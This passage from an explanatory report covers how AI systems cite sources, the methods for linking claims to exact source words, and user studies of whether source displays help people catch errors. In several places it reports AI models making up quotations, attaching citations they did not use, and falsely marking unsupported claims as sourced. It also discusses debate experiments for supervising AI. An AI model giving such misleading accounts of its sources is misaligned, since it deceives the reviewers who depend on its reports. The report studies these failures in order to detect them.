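A link connects a paragraph, a sentence or a few words in the report to a whole source document, or to a page, passage or sentence within it. Scope errors happen when readers think a link covers more of the report's words than it does. The more narrowly the link points within the source, the less a reviewer has to read to check a claim.

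### A citation after every sentence

The simplest method is to cite a source after every sentence that has one. If the system did this accurately, the last two Marrowby sentences would visibly have no citation.

In *LAQuer*, Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025) tested ALCE, a well-known method that prompts a model to end each sentence with the number of a document. They split the model's text into single facts, about 2.6 per sentence, and used an automatic checker to judge whether the cited documents supported each one. In answers to questions, the documents supported 56% of the facts, and 14% of the facts had no citation. The citations also didn't show where in the source to look, and the cited text averaged 2,346 words, excluding words such as "the" and "of".

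A citation at the end of a sentence also can't show that its source supports only half of the sentence, as was the case with some of the Wikipedia citations.

### Quotations that a program can check

A system can also quote the words that support a claim, so that a program can search for them in a stored copy of the source. The review has no sentence about injuries, so the search wouldn't find any quotation the system made up to support the injury figure. The same check would have caught the sentences that Deloitte wrongly attributed to a judge and the invented quotations in Vandermeersch's newsletter.

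The search is necessary because models don't always copy accurately. *Attribution Gradients* (2025), which describes a tool for examining cited AI answers, reports that some of the evidence its model extracted was not verbatim. LAQuer, the system that Hirsch and colleagues built, looks for an exact match first and then an approximate one. If both fail, it prompts the model again, up to five times.

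Approximate matching is risky with numbers. If the review said "the average rose from 410 to 560 cyclists a day" and the system quoted it with 660 in place of 560, 46 of the 47 characters would still match. A safer program would ignore differences in line breaks and quotation mark style but require every letter and digit to match. Even then, a failed match doesn't prove that the system invented the quotation, because the program may have a bad copy of the source. One PDF in *Attribution Gradients* consisted of images of text, and the researchers had to leave it out.

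An exact match proves only that the words are in the source. The system could put a genuine quotation about cyclist counts next to the injury figure, and the quotation would still pass the check. Readers would see the problem if they compared the two, but they might miss it if they saw only a "quotation verified" note.

### Choosing the passages first

In source-first writing, the system picks passages from its sources before it writes about them. One such system, Attribute First, marks the relevant passages in the documents and then writes from those alone. In *Ground Every Sentence*, Xia, Wang and colleagues have the model alternate between producing a reference and writing the claim that rests on it. These methods can keep a system from writing an unsupported claim. The Marrowby system would have had no passage about injuries to choose, and so nothing to base its third sentence on.

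Attribute First also gives the reader much less to read. In tests by Hirsch and colleagues, the chosen passages averaged 43 words for answers to questions and 33 for summaries. The automatic checker found support for 84% of the facts in the answers but only 58% in the summaries. The researchers suspect the passages left out context, such as the name of the person a sentence is about. When they checked 20 examples of each kind by hand, they found support for 54% of the facts in both.

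The chosen passages show what the model was given, but not necessarily what it used, because it can still add things from memory. Abbas and colleagues changed a date in every passage and found that some answers still gave the original date.

### Links to exact characters

Anthropic's *Citations* documents a feature of the API, the interface through which developers use the company's Claude models. It works in three steps:

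1. The developer supplies documents, and the service splits plain text and PDFs into sentences.
2. Claude writes the answer and adds pointers to the sentences it cites.
3. The service turns each pointer into the cited words and their location, and returns the answer in blocks of text, each with its own citations.

In one of Anthropic's examples, the block "the grass is green" cites characters 0 to 20 of a short document. The words before it, "According to the document", form a separate block with no citation. A citation can therefore apply to only part of a sentence in the report. The source passage it points to is at least a sentence long, unless the developer divides the document more finely. For PDFs, the citation gives a page number instead of a character range.

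The service takes the cited words from the document, so the model can't misquote them. Anthropic also says the feature won't cite documents or locations that the developer didn't supply. These safeguards rule out invented quotations and, as long as the developer's documents are genuine, fabricated sources, but they don't establish that the cited words support the claim.

In the Marrowby paragraph, an uncited injury sentence would appear in the data as a block without citations, but so would a heading. In a response that the software developer Simon Willison posted on his blog, for example, a paraphrased sentence links to characters 288 to 531 of the source, and the heading after it has no citation. What readers see also depends on the developer. A website that put all the links at the end of each paragraph would recreate the Marrowby problem even if the data were correct.

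### Searching for a source

Other systems look for passages that match text a model has written. One, SAFE, does this sentence by sentence while the model is still writing. *Think Before You Attribute* (Batista, Vatai and Wahib, 2025) describes an earlier version that worked on finished answers. A classifier first predicts whether a sentence needs no reference, one or several, using features such as its length and the number of names in it. The system then picks the passage, or pair of passages, closest in meaning to the sentence.

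The classifier was right about 96% of the time on sentences that the researchers had cleaned by hand, where always predicting one reference would have been right 84% of the time. On two uncleaned sets, it scored 71% and 64%, about the same as always predicting one reference.

A more serious limitation is that the classifier uses only the sentence, not the sources. "Injuries to cyclists on the road fell by 38%" seems to need a reference, so the system would attach the closest passage, probably the cyclist counts. Batista and colleagues saw this happen when ChatGPT made up parts of its summary of a paper. Their system linked the invented sentences to seemingly random parts of the paper because it had no way to report that nothing matched.

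With LAQuer, the reader starts the search by selecting a phrase. The system rewrites the phrase to make sense on its own, then uses a language model to find the supporting words in the sources. In one example, the reader selects "They deserve to know what they are eating", and the system uses the previous sentence to identify "they" as consumers. This avoids the scope error because the reader decides which words the link should cover, so the planner could select just "fell by 38%".

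When LAQuer searched all the documents behind answers to questions, it cut the text a reader had to check from about 4,600 words to 38. According to the automatic checker, the share of facts that the text supported fell only from 71% to 65% for these answers, but from 85% to 50% for summaries. LAQuer returned a passage for every fact in these tests, although a small check by the researchers suggests that even the full documents didn't support about 9% of the facts. The planner might therefore get a passage about something else, when it would be more useful to learn that no passage supports the claim.

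### Records and searches

A record made while a system writes a sentence shows what it was working from, whereas a later search can only find text that agrees with the sentence. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between methods that embed marks in advance and methods that infer afterwards where text came from. The paper's own system, which matches claims in AI answers to claims in scientific papers, is of the second kind.

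A search can hide unfaithful citation because it finds the same passage whether the system read the source first or wrote from memory.

A wide enough search will also find something for nearly any plausible claim. If each unrelated document has a probability *p* of seeming to support a claim, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* documents does is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

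With *p* = 1%, the chance is 10% for ten documents and 63% for a hundred. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that LAQuer could also handle text that a model writes from its own knowledge, by retrieving documents after the model has finished. Every link would then point to a document that the model did not use when writing the text.

Searching for a source is still a good way to check whether a claim is supported, especially if the search can return no result. PaperTrail marks the claims in an answer that it finds no support for. Ernst, Slobodkin and colleagues, in *Where Did That Come From?*, propose linking even wrong sentences to the source, which makes the error easier to locate. If a report gave 660 cyclists a day and its source gave 560, the link would lead to the correct figure. Such a link would need a clear label, or readers would take it for support.

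Some models, including Claude, write citations along with their text. This method falls between recording which sources a model used and searching for supporting sources afterwards, because the model names a source as it writes, but nothing shows that it used that source. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that cite this way and acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether a model had reasoned from its evidence or attached it afterwards.

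### How much of the source to cite

Wang and colleagues were testing how the size of the cited passage affects the quality of citations. They gave four models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, 585 questions about long documents. The models always saw the whole document but could cite it only in fixed chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. The researchers compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text, and scored them with

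F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*P* is the share of cited chunks that contain anything relevant. *R* is 1 if the chunks together fully support the statement, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. These are the average scores for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Sentences cited per statement | Smallest chunk compared | Score | Best chunk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 1 sentence | 0.51 | 2 sentences | 0.59 |
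| 4–7 | 1 sentence | 0.51 | 4 sentences | 0.69 |
| 8–15 | 1 sentence | 0.37 | 8 sentences | 0.67 |
| 16–31 | 2 sentences | 0.40 | 4 sentences | 0.68 |
| 32–63 | 4 sentences | 0.50 | 32 sentences | 0.69 |

Across 16 comparisons, covering all four models and statements that cited at least four sentences, the best chunk size scored between 2% and 97% higher than the smallest, with a median of 40%. In the half of the comparisons where the smallest chunk was a single sentence, the median gain was 50%. The best size was usually four to eight sentences. Changing the chunk size barely affected whether the answers were correct.

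A sentence cited on its own can lose the context that makes it evidence. In an example from the study, the answer depended on a relationship involving someone called Alberic III, which was explained over several sentences in the source. The model answered correctly but cited only the sentence with the name. The Marrowby review might have the same problem if it contained the passage "We counted cyclists on Mill Road before the lane opened and over the following year. The daily average was 410. It is now 560." A reader shown only the last sentence wouldn't know what "it" refers to.

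The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because the scoring favours larger chunks. Suppose a model cites nine sentences, three of which are relevant and together support the statement. If it cites them one at a time, *P* is 3/9 and F1 is 0.5. If it cites them in three chunks, each with one relevant sentence, *P* and F1 are both 1, although the reader gets the same text. Wang and colleagues reply that *R* doesn't have this bias and usually falls with the largest chunks. The fall in *R* explains why very large chunks do worse, but not how much of the gain from single sentences to medium-sized chunks is real.

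The researchers also picked the best chunk size after seeing the results. When they chose a size for each task using half the questions and tested it on the other half, the average gain over single sentences was 23%. The main analysis leaves out statements that cite exactly one sentence, the case supporters of narrow citation have in mind.

Narrow links could save readers a lot of reading. Hirsch and colleagues analysed a set of summaries that people had matched to their sources. The text needed to check one fact averaged 128 characters, compared with about 4,700 for the full documents. But a narrow link helps only if it points to the right words. When models in the granularity study cited 8 to 15 sentences one at a time, only 30–39% of those sentences were relevant. The researchers who labelled a sample had the impression that they often had to read beyond citations of one or two sentences,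 and that with chunks of 16 or more, most of their effort went into finding the relevant part. They didn't time either task.

The study varied only what the links pointed to in the source, so its results don't count against linking narrow spans of the report, which readers need because scope errors happen there. A report could link the exact words "rose from 410 to 560 a day" to the whole paragraph in the review, with the key sentence highlighted.

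### The Marrowby paragraph with marks

The table marks each part of the Marrowby paragraph as quoted, paraphrased, inferred or without a source. The labels depend on two assumptions, that the review gives the opening date in the same words as the report and that it gives the cyclist counts in the three sentences above.

| Words in the report | Mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Marrowby opened a protected cycle lane on Mill Road in March 2024. | Quoted | The same sentence on page 1 of the review |
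| Over the next twelve months the average number of cyclists on the road rose from 410 to 560 a day. | Paraphrased | The paragraph on page 4 that gives both counts |
| Injuries to cyclists on the road fell by 38% over the same period. | No source | None |
| The lane has persuaded many residents to give up driving to work. | Inferred | The system's own conclusion from the counts on page 4 |

This four-way scheme is only an illustration. It closely resembles one in *TROVE* (2025), a test of how well models trace text to its sources. *TROVE*'s labels are quotation, compression, inference and others. "Others" includes sentences that contradict or negate a source, so it is broader than "no source".

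One citation after four sentences could cover any of 15 combinations of them (2<sup>4</sup> − 1), or only four if it must cover an unbroken run ending at the citation. Marking every clause, including those with no source, leaves only one possibility. Leaving unsourced clauses unmarked would work for readers who know the convention, but others might assume that those clauses share the next citation. Marking them explicitly also lets a program find any clause that the system failed to mark.

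Each mark applies to a clause because a sentence can have more than one origin. If the system had written "The number of cyclists rose by 37% and injuries fell by 38%", the first half could be calculated from the two counts, but the second half would have no source.

"Inferred" is the least precise of the four marks. *TROVE* uses "inference" for conclusions that follow logically from the source. The 37% rise meets that definition but the claim about residents giving up driving doesn't, so a more careful scheme would mark them differently. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists nine kinds of statement that a trustworthy synthesis of research should keep apart, including the authors' hypotheses, conflicting evidence and the reviewing system's own conclusions.

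### When the marks are wrong

If the system wrongly marks the injury figure "paraphrased, page 4", the planner can read the mark correctly and still be wrong about what the review says. The error is then a false statement in the report, rather than the reader misreading how much a citation covers. The false mark is also more convincing than a badly placed citation because it names a page.

*GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can mark their own text. After each sentence, the model had to name the supporting sentence in a source and say whether it had quoted that sentence, compressed it or drawn an inference from it. The researchers scored these marks out of 100 by exact agreement with marks that experts had checked. GPT-5 put its marks in the right format in nearly every answer but scored only 18. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 43, and a small model the researchers trained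 for the task scored 51.

These scores probably understate the marks' accuracy, since a model could name a different sentence that supports the claim equally well. When only the document had to match, the trained model scored 92. Newer models may also do better. But the models had much more trouble with compression and inference than with quotation, which is the only type a simple program can check.

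The *GenProve* scheme also has no mark for text without a source. The model must name a source for every sentence it writes, and the researchers corrected or removed training examples whose cited passages didn't fully support a sentence. A model trained this way would have to tie the injury figure to something in the review.

A more cautious system could mark every clause "no source" until a separate check found support for it. Suppose a report has 54 supported claims and six unsupported ones, and the check makes mistakes at the same rates as Claude Opus 5.5 did with the numbers in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' audit. On average, about four unsupported claims and three supported ones would keep the "no source" mark. Rechecking the three supported claims would take a reviewer a few minutes. The other two unsupported claims would be among about 53 marked as having a source. A reviewer who checked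 five of those 53 at random would miss both 82% of the time.

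## User tests of source displays

Marks like these are useful only if they help people catch more errors. Researchers have tested several related displays, including retrieved passages, AI explanations, highlighted links and checked quotations. Most of the displays they timed made checking faster. Some helped people find errors, but others made errors easier to miss.

### Full text, passages or an explanation

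Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared three ways of helping people check facts that an AI system had extracted from documents. Their 162 participants, all in the United States, judged 15 answers about three news articles on threatened animals. The answers included details such as where a study took place and what it found. A third of the participants could open the full article, another third saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the rest saw an AI model's explanation of the answer.

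The AI model had extracted all 15 answers correctly, so the researchers told it to write plausible wrong ones as well, and showed each participant wrong answers about 30% of the time. One wrong answer gave a study's location as Canada instead of Scotland. The researchers then asked the model to justify every answer, right or wrong. Sometimes it explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead, and they left those explanations in.

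| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers, from 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

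The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people who saw explanations caught significantly fewer of the wrong answers. The paper shows those results only as a graph. The estimates in the table come from its other figures, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong:

share of wrong answers caught = ½ + (accuracy − acceptance) / (2 × 0.3)

People given explanations accepted nearly every right answer, so their overall accuracy could be high even though they missed most of the errors. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have had the highest overall accuracy, at 92%, compared with 89% for the full-article group and 84% for the paragraph group. The explanation group would still have missed six in ten errors. Its members also felt no less sure of their judgments than the other groups.

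The paragraphs had a different drawback. They led people to reject more right answers, and this seems to have happened mainly with answers that drew on several parts of an article. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected answers they couldn't fully check. For a reviewer, rejecting a right answer is usually a less serious mistake than letting an error through.

These results describe people who looked at the material, because the researchers discarded an article's results if a participant hadn't opened the full text, or had opened the paragraphs or explanations for fewer than four of its five answers. People in Ding and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, rarely checked the citations.

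### Evidence alongside explanations

People in the explanation group couldn't see the article, which may be why they did so badly. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), non-experts judged claims and an AI system's verdicts on them, and could open the underlying documents on the same screen. About two thirds opened every document. When the evidence was available, explanations didn't necessarily lead people to accept wrong verdicts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this study, reports that people used the evidence less when they had an explanation, but consulted it when the explanation seemed flawed or insufficient. A convincing explanation of a false claim would therefore give them less reason to check the evidence.

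*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sources also made people rely more on right answers, though by less than explanations did, but made them rely less on wrong ones.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, studied errors that arose naturally in answers by Google's Gemini models. They took 1,918 sentences from these answers and built an AI checker that searched the web for evidence. The checker was more accurate than people overall, but on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people working alone.

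The researchers tried ten ways of showing the checker's work to people judging the difficult sentences. Showing its verdicts and confidence led people to follow its mistakes. Showing search results and quoted evidence, without the checker's reasoning or verdicts, helped when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When people with this evidence took over the 280 difficult sentences, accuracy on the whole set was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people worked alone. This implies that people with the evidence were about 85% accurate on the difficult sentences.

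As people became more practised, the evidence stopped helping them and the more leading displays made them less accurate. Experienced reviewers might therefore gain little from a display that helps beginners. They might still benefit from one that shows which words a citation covers, because they can't learn this from practice at judging facts.

### PaperTrail

Martin-Boyle and colleagues built PaperTrail, a system that matches claims in a chatbot's answers with claims in papers. It shows the papers' relevant claims in teal if an answer includes them and in red if the answer omits them.

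The researchers tested PaperTrail on 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each person edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, one comparing four papers on Mars exploration and the other defending one of those papers against criticism. They could ask a chatbot about the papers as they worked. They had PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary source links for the other. Clicking one of these links displayed the matching text from a paper.

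People trusted the AI model less after using PaperTrail than after using the ordinary links, with average ratings of 3.68 and 4.22 out of 7. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

*Behaviour* didn't measurably change. The researchers compared each draft with the edited version, ignoring common words such as "the", and calculated

reliance = 1 − (words added, removed or replaced) / (words in the longer version)

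A score of 1 means that the person changed nothing. The averages were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it.

The researchers didn't assess whether people removed unsupported claims from the drafts, which were written by a Gemini model and contained whatever errors it had made. The reliance score can't show this either. In a draft with 150 words that count toward the score, correcting one false figure lowers it only from 1 to 0.993, so someone who fixed the worst error in the draft would score almost the same as someone who changed nothing.

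PaperTrail also marked claims in the chatbot's answers but not in the drafts. To check a sentence in a draft, people had to ask the chatbot about it or open the papers. They had about 20 minutes for each task, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a question that wasn't on a prepared list. More than half of the participants mentioned time pressure, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use than the ordinary links. The experiment therefore shows only that marking claims can make people warier without making them edit more, not that marking is useless.

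### Highlighted links

The best result for highlighting comes from Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*. They showed people GPT-4's summaries of medical notes next to the notes themselves. In one version, hovering over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching words in the note. The other version had no links between the summary and the note.

Twenty people answered questions about summaries containing real GPT-4 errors, some of which contradicted the source note while others added information that wasn't in it. With the links, people answered 70% of the questions correctly and took 1.8 minutes on average. Without the links, they could still see the note, but they answered 12.5% correctly and took 2.9 minutes. They were about as confident in their answers without the links as with them.

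However, the researchers had written the questions so that people needed to resolve a disagreement between the summary and the note. Readers of a report have to decide for themselves which sentences to question. The notes were also only about 300 words long. Searching a long council review without links would take more time, so links might save more effort there, but people might also be less willing to follow them.

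The tool described in *Attribution Gradients* links each claim in an AI answer to passages that support or contradict it. Fifteen graduate and medical students used it for one ten-minute task and a chatbot loaded with the same papers for another. They then rewrote a claim from memory to reflect the evidence. A grader who didn't know which tool each student had used scored the rewritten claims for faithfulness to the evidence. The average score was 4.00 with the linking tool and 2.87 with the chatbot.

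The students also said whether ten pieces of evidence had appeared in their sources. They were right 51% of the time after using the links and 17% after using the chatbot, with "I don't recall" counted as wrong. Without those answers, accuracy was about 85% with the links and 43% with the chatbot, and the chatbot figure was no better than guessing. The comparison favoured the links because the researchers had used them to choose the evidence. The researchers also didn't ask which paper the evidence had come from, so they tested item memory, not source memory.

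*HoT* (2025), short for "highlighted chain of thought", found that highlighting made wrong answers more convincing. In this method, an AI model highlights the important facts in a question and the places where its reasoning uses them. Sixty-three students judged whether AI answers to arithmetic and reading problems were correct. Some saw the highlights, and others saw the same text without them. Half of the answers were wrong, all because of mistakes the models had made themselves.

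| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers judged correctly | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 55% | 72% |
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |

If the two groups were about the same size, the 17-point drop in accuracy on wrong answers is too large to be due to chance, but the gain on right answers could be. If both measured effects are accurate, the highlights would improve overall accuracy whenever fewer than about a quarter of the answers were wrong. The researchers also expect a benefit on realistic sets of questions, where most answers are right. But even there, students would accept 45% of the wrong answers with highlights and 28% without them.

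The two kinds of highlighting may have had opposite effects because they exposed different errors. In the medical summaries, a link could take the reader to words that contradicted the summary, and a phrase with no basis in the note might have no link. In the arithmetic problems, a highlighted number could be copied correctly from the question and then used in a faulty calculation, which the highlight would not reveal.

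Both situations arise in the Marrowby paragraph. Links would probably help with the injury figure, because the council's review contains nothing to link it to. They could do harm if the sentence about residents giving up driving had a highlighted link to the cyclist counts, which are real but don't support it.

### Debates with verified quotations

Some early research on quotations comes from experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their human judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of an AI model argue for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't read. When a debater quoted the story, a program marked the quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

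Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after reading a debate, 78% of the time when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, and 60% of the time with no help. The adviser argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases. The researchers planted the errors in this study by assigning someone to defend the wrong answer.

These figures don't show how much the verification marks helped, because every human judge who had AI help saw them. The researchers removed the quotations only in a test with AI judges, which became less accurate. The AI judges did best when they saw quotations without arguments, because arguments helped the side that was wrong. In later experiments by Jain and colleagues, people also did better with evidence alone than with the AI's reasoning and verdict added. The same paper describes research on debate as mixed, with benefits only when the debaters know something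 the judge doesn't.

A verified quotation can still fail to support the conclusion. In these debates, one side always argued for a wrong answer but could still quote the story accurately. Khan and colleagues examined the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the usual cause was a weak argument for the right answer, often because the debater had chosen poor quotations. An opponent in a debate can point out that a quotation is irrelevant, but readers of a report have to notice this themselves.

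### Finding errors or checking faster

The table compares the studies on whether people found more errors.

| Display and comparison | Errors | Did people find more errors? | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs, compared with full article (Irons and colleagues) | Planted | About as many | Faster |
| AI explanation, compared with full article (Irons and colleagues) | Planted | Fewer | Faster, more trust |
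| Quoted evidence, compared with no help (Jain and colleagues) | Natural | Probably, since overall accuracy rose | Benefit faded with practice |
| PaperTrail, compared with source links (Martin-Boyle and colleagues) | Natural | Not measured | Less trust, similar amount of editing |
| Phrase links, compared with no links (Kambhamettu and colleagues) | Natural, selected | Yes, when questions pointed to them | Faster, similar confidence |
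| Evidence links, compared with chatbot (*Attribution Gradients*) | Natural | Not measured | More faithful rewriting |
| Highlighted facts, compared with no highlights (*HoT*) | Natural, selected | Fewer | Faster |
| Debate with verified quotations, compared with no help (Khan and colleagues) | Planted | Yes, but the marks had no separate test on people | Better than a single adviser |

Neither speed nor confidence is a reliable sign that a display helps people catch errors. Phrase links and highlighted facts both saved time, but people caught far more errors with phrase links and fewer with highlighted facts. Confidence stayed about the same both when error detection rose with phrase links and when it fell in the experiment by Irons and colleagues.

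Planted errors let researchers know exactly what people should find, but they may differ from the errors AI systems make. Most of the planted errors in the Irons experiment contradicted a fact in the article, such as the study's real location. The Marrowby review contains no injury figure, and confirming that something is missing is harder than spotting a contradiction.

Natural errors are more realistic, but researchers often select them so that participants see many of them. Half of the answers in *HoT* were wrong, as was every summary in the first part of the medical study. A reviewer who has just read 40 sound claims may be less alert than those participants, so a display could help them less than these results suggest.

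### An experiment on which source supports which claim

None of these studies asked readers to say which source supported each claim, so none measured scope errors or source misattributions directly. An experiment could measure both by giving people the same report in two formats, one with ordinary citations at the ends of paragraphs and one that marks the exact words each source supports and labels the rest "no source".

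The report might contain 24 claims, with 16 supported by one of four invented sources and eight unsupported. The researchers would pair the same report, word for word, with several sets of sources, so that each claim had support for some readers and not for others. This would stop people from succeeding by guessing what a council would publish. Some unsupported claims should be plausible facts and others inferences, since highlighting may affect the two differently.

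To measure scope errors, the researchers would ask readers, with the report still open, to name the source for each claim or answer "no source" or "can't tell". A week later, without the report, the readers would answer the same questions about the 24 claims mixed with new ones. This time they could also say that a claim hadn't been in the report. The new claims would let the researchers use the multinomial model to separate memory from guessing.

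Answering the first set of questions could improve memory, so half of the readers should take only the delayed test. Readers shouldn't be able to open the sources in the main experiment, because the results would then depend on both how they understand the citations and whether they check them. A follow-up could provide the sources, include a few false marks, and record whether readers notice them.

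The researchers should report two error rates: the share of unsupported claims that readers credit to a source, and the share of supported claims that readers credit to no source or the wrong one. A format that only made readers suspicious would lower the first rate and raise the second.

Suppose readers make scope errors on half of the unsupported claims when they see ordinary citations. If each reader sees eight such claims and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.3 (a guess), about 150 readers per format would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%. Testing two formats on two schedules would therefore require about 600 people, or 800 if a quarter didn't return after a week.

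The delayed test could also show whether the marks help readers remember that a claim had no source, as well as preventing scope errors. In the earlier worked example, readers misattributed an unsupported claim 55% of the time when half of them had made a scope error. If marked spans eliminated scope errors but did nothing for memory, the rate would fall to 39%. If the "no source" label also raised the chance of remembering that a claim had no source from 0.4 to 0.6, the rate would fall to 27%. These values are invented, but if the rate stayed near 39%, people would still need to reopen the report before repeating a figure from memory, however well it was marked.
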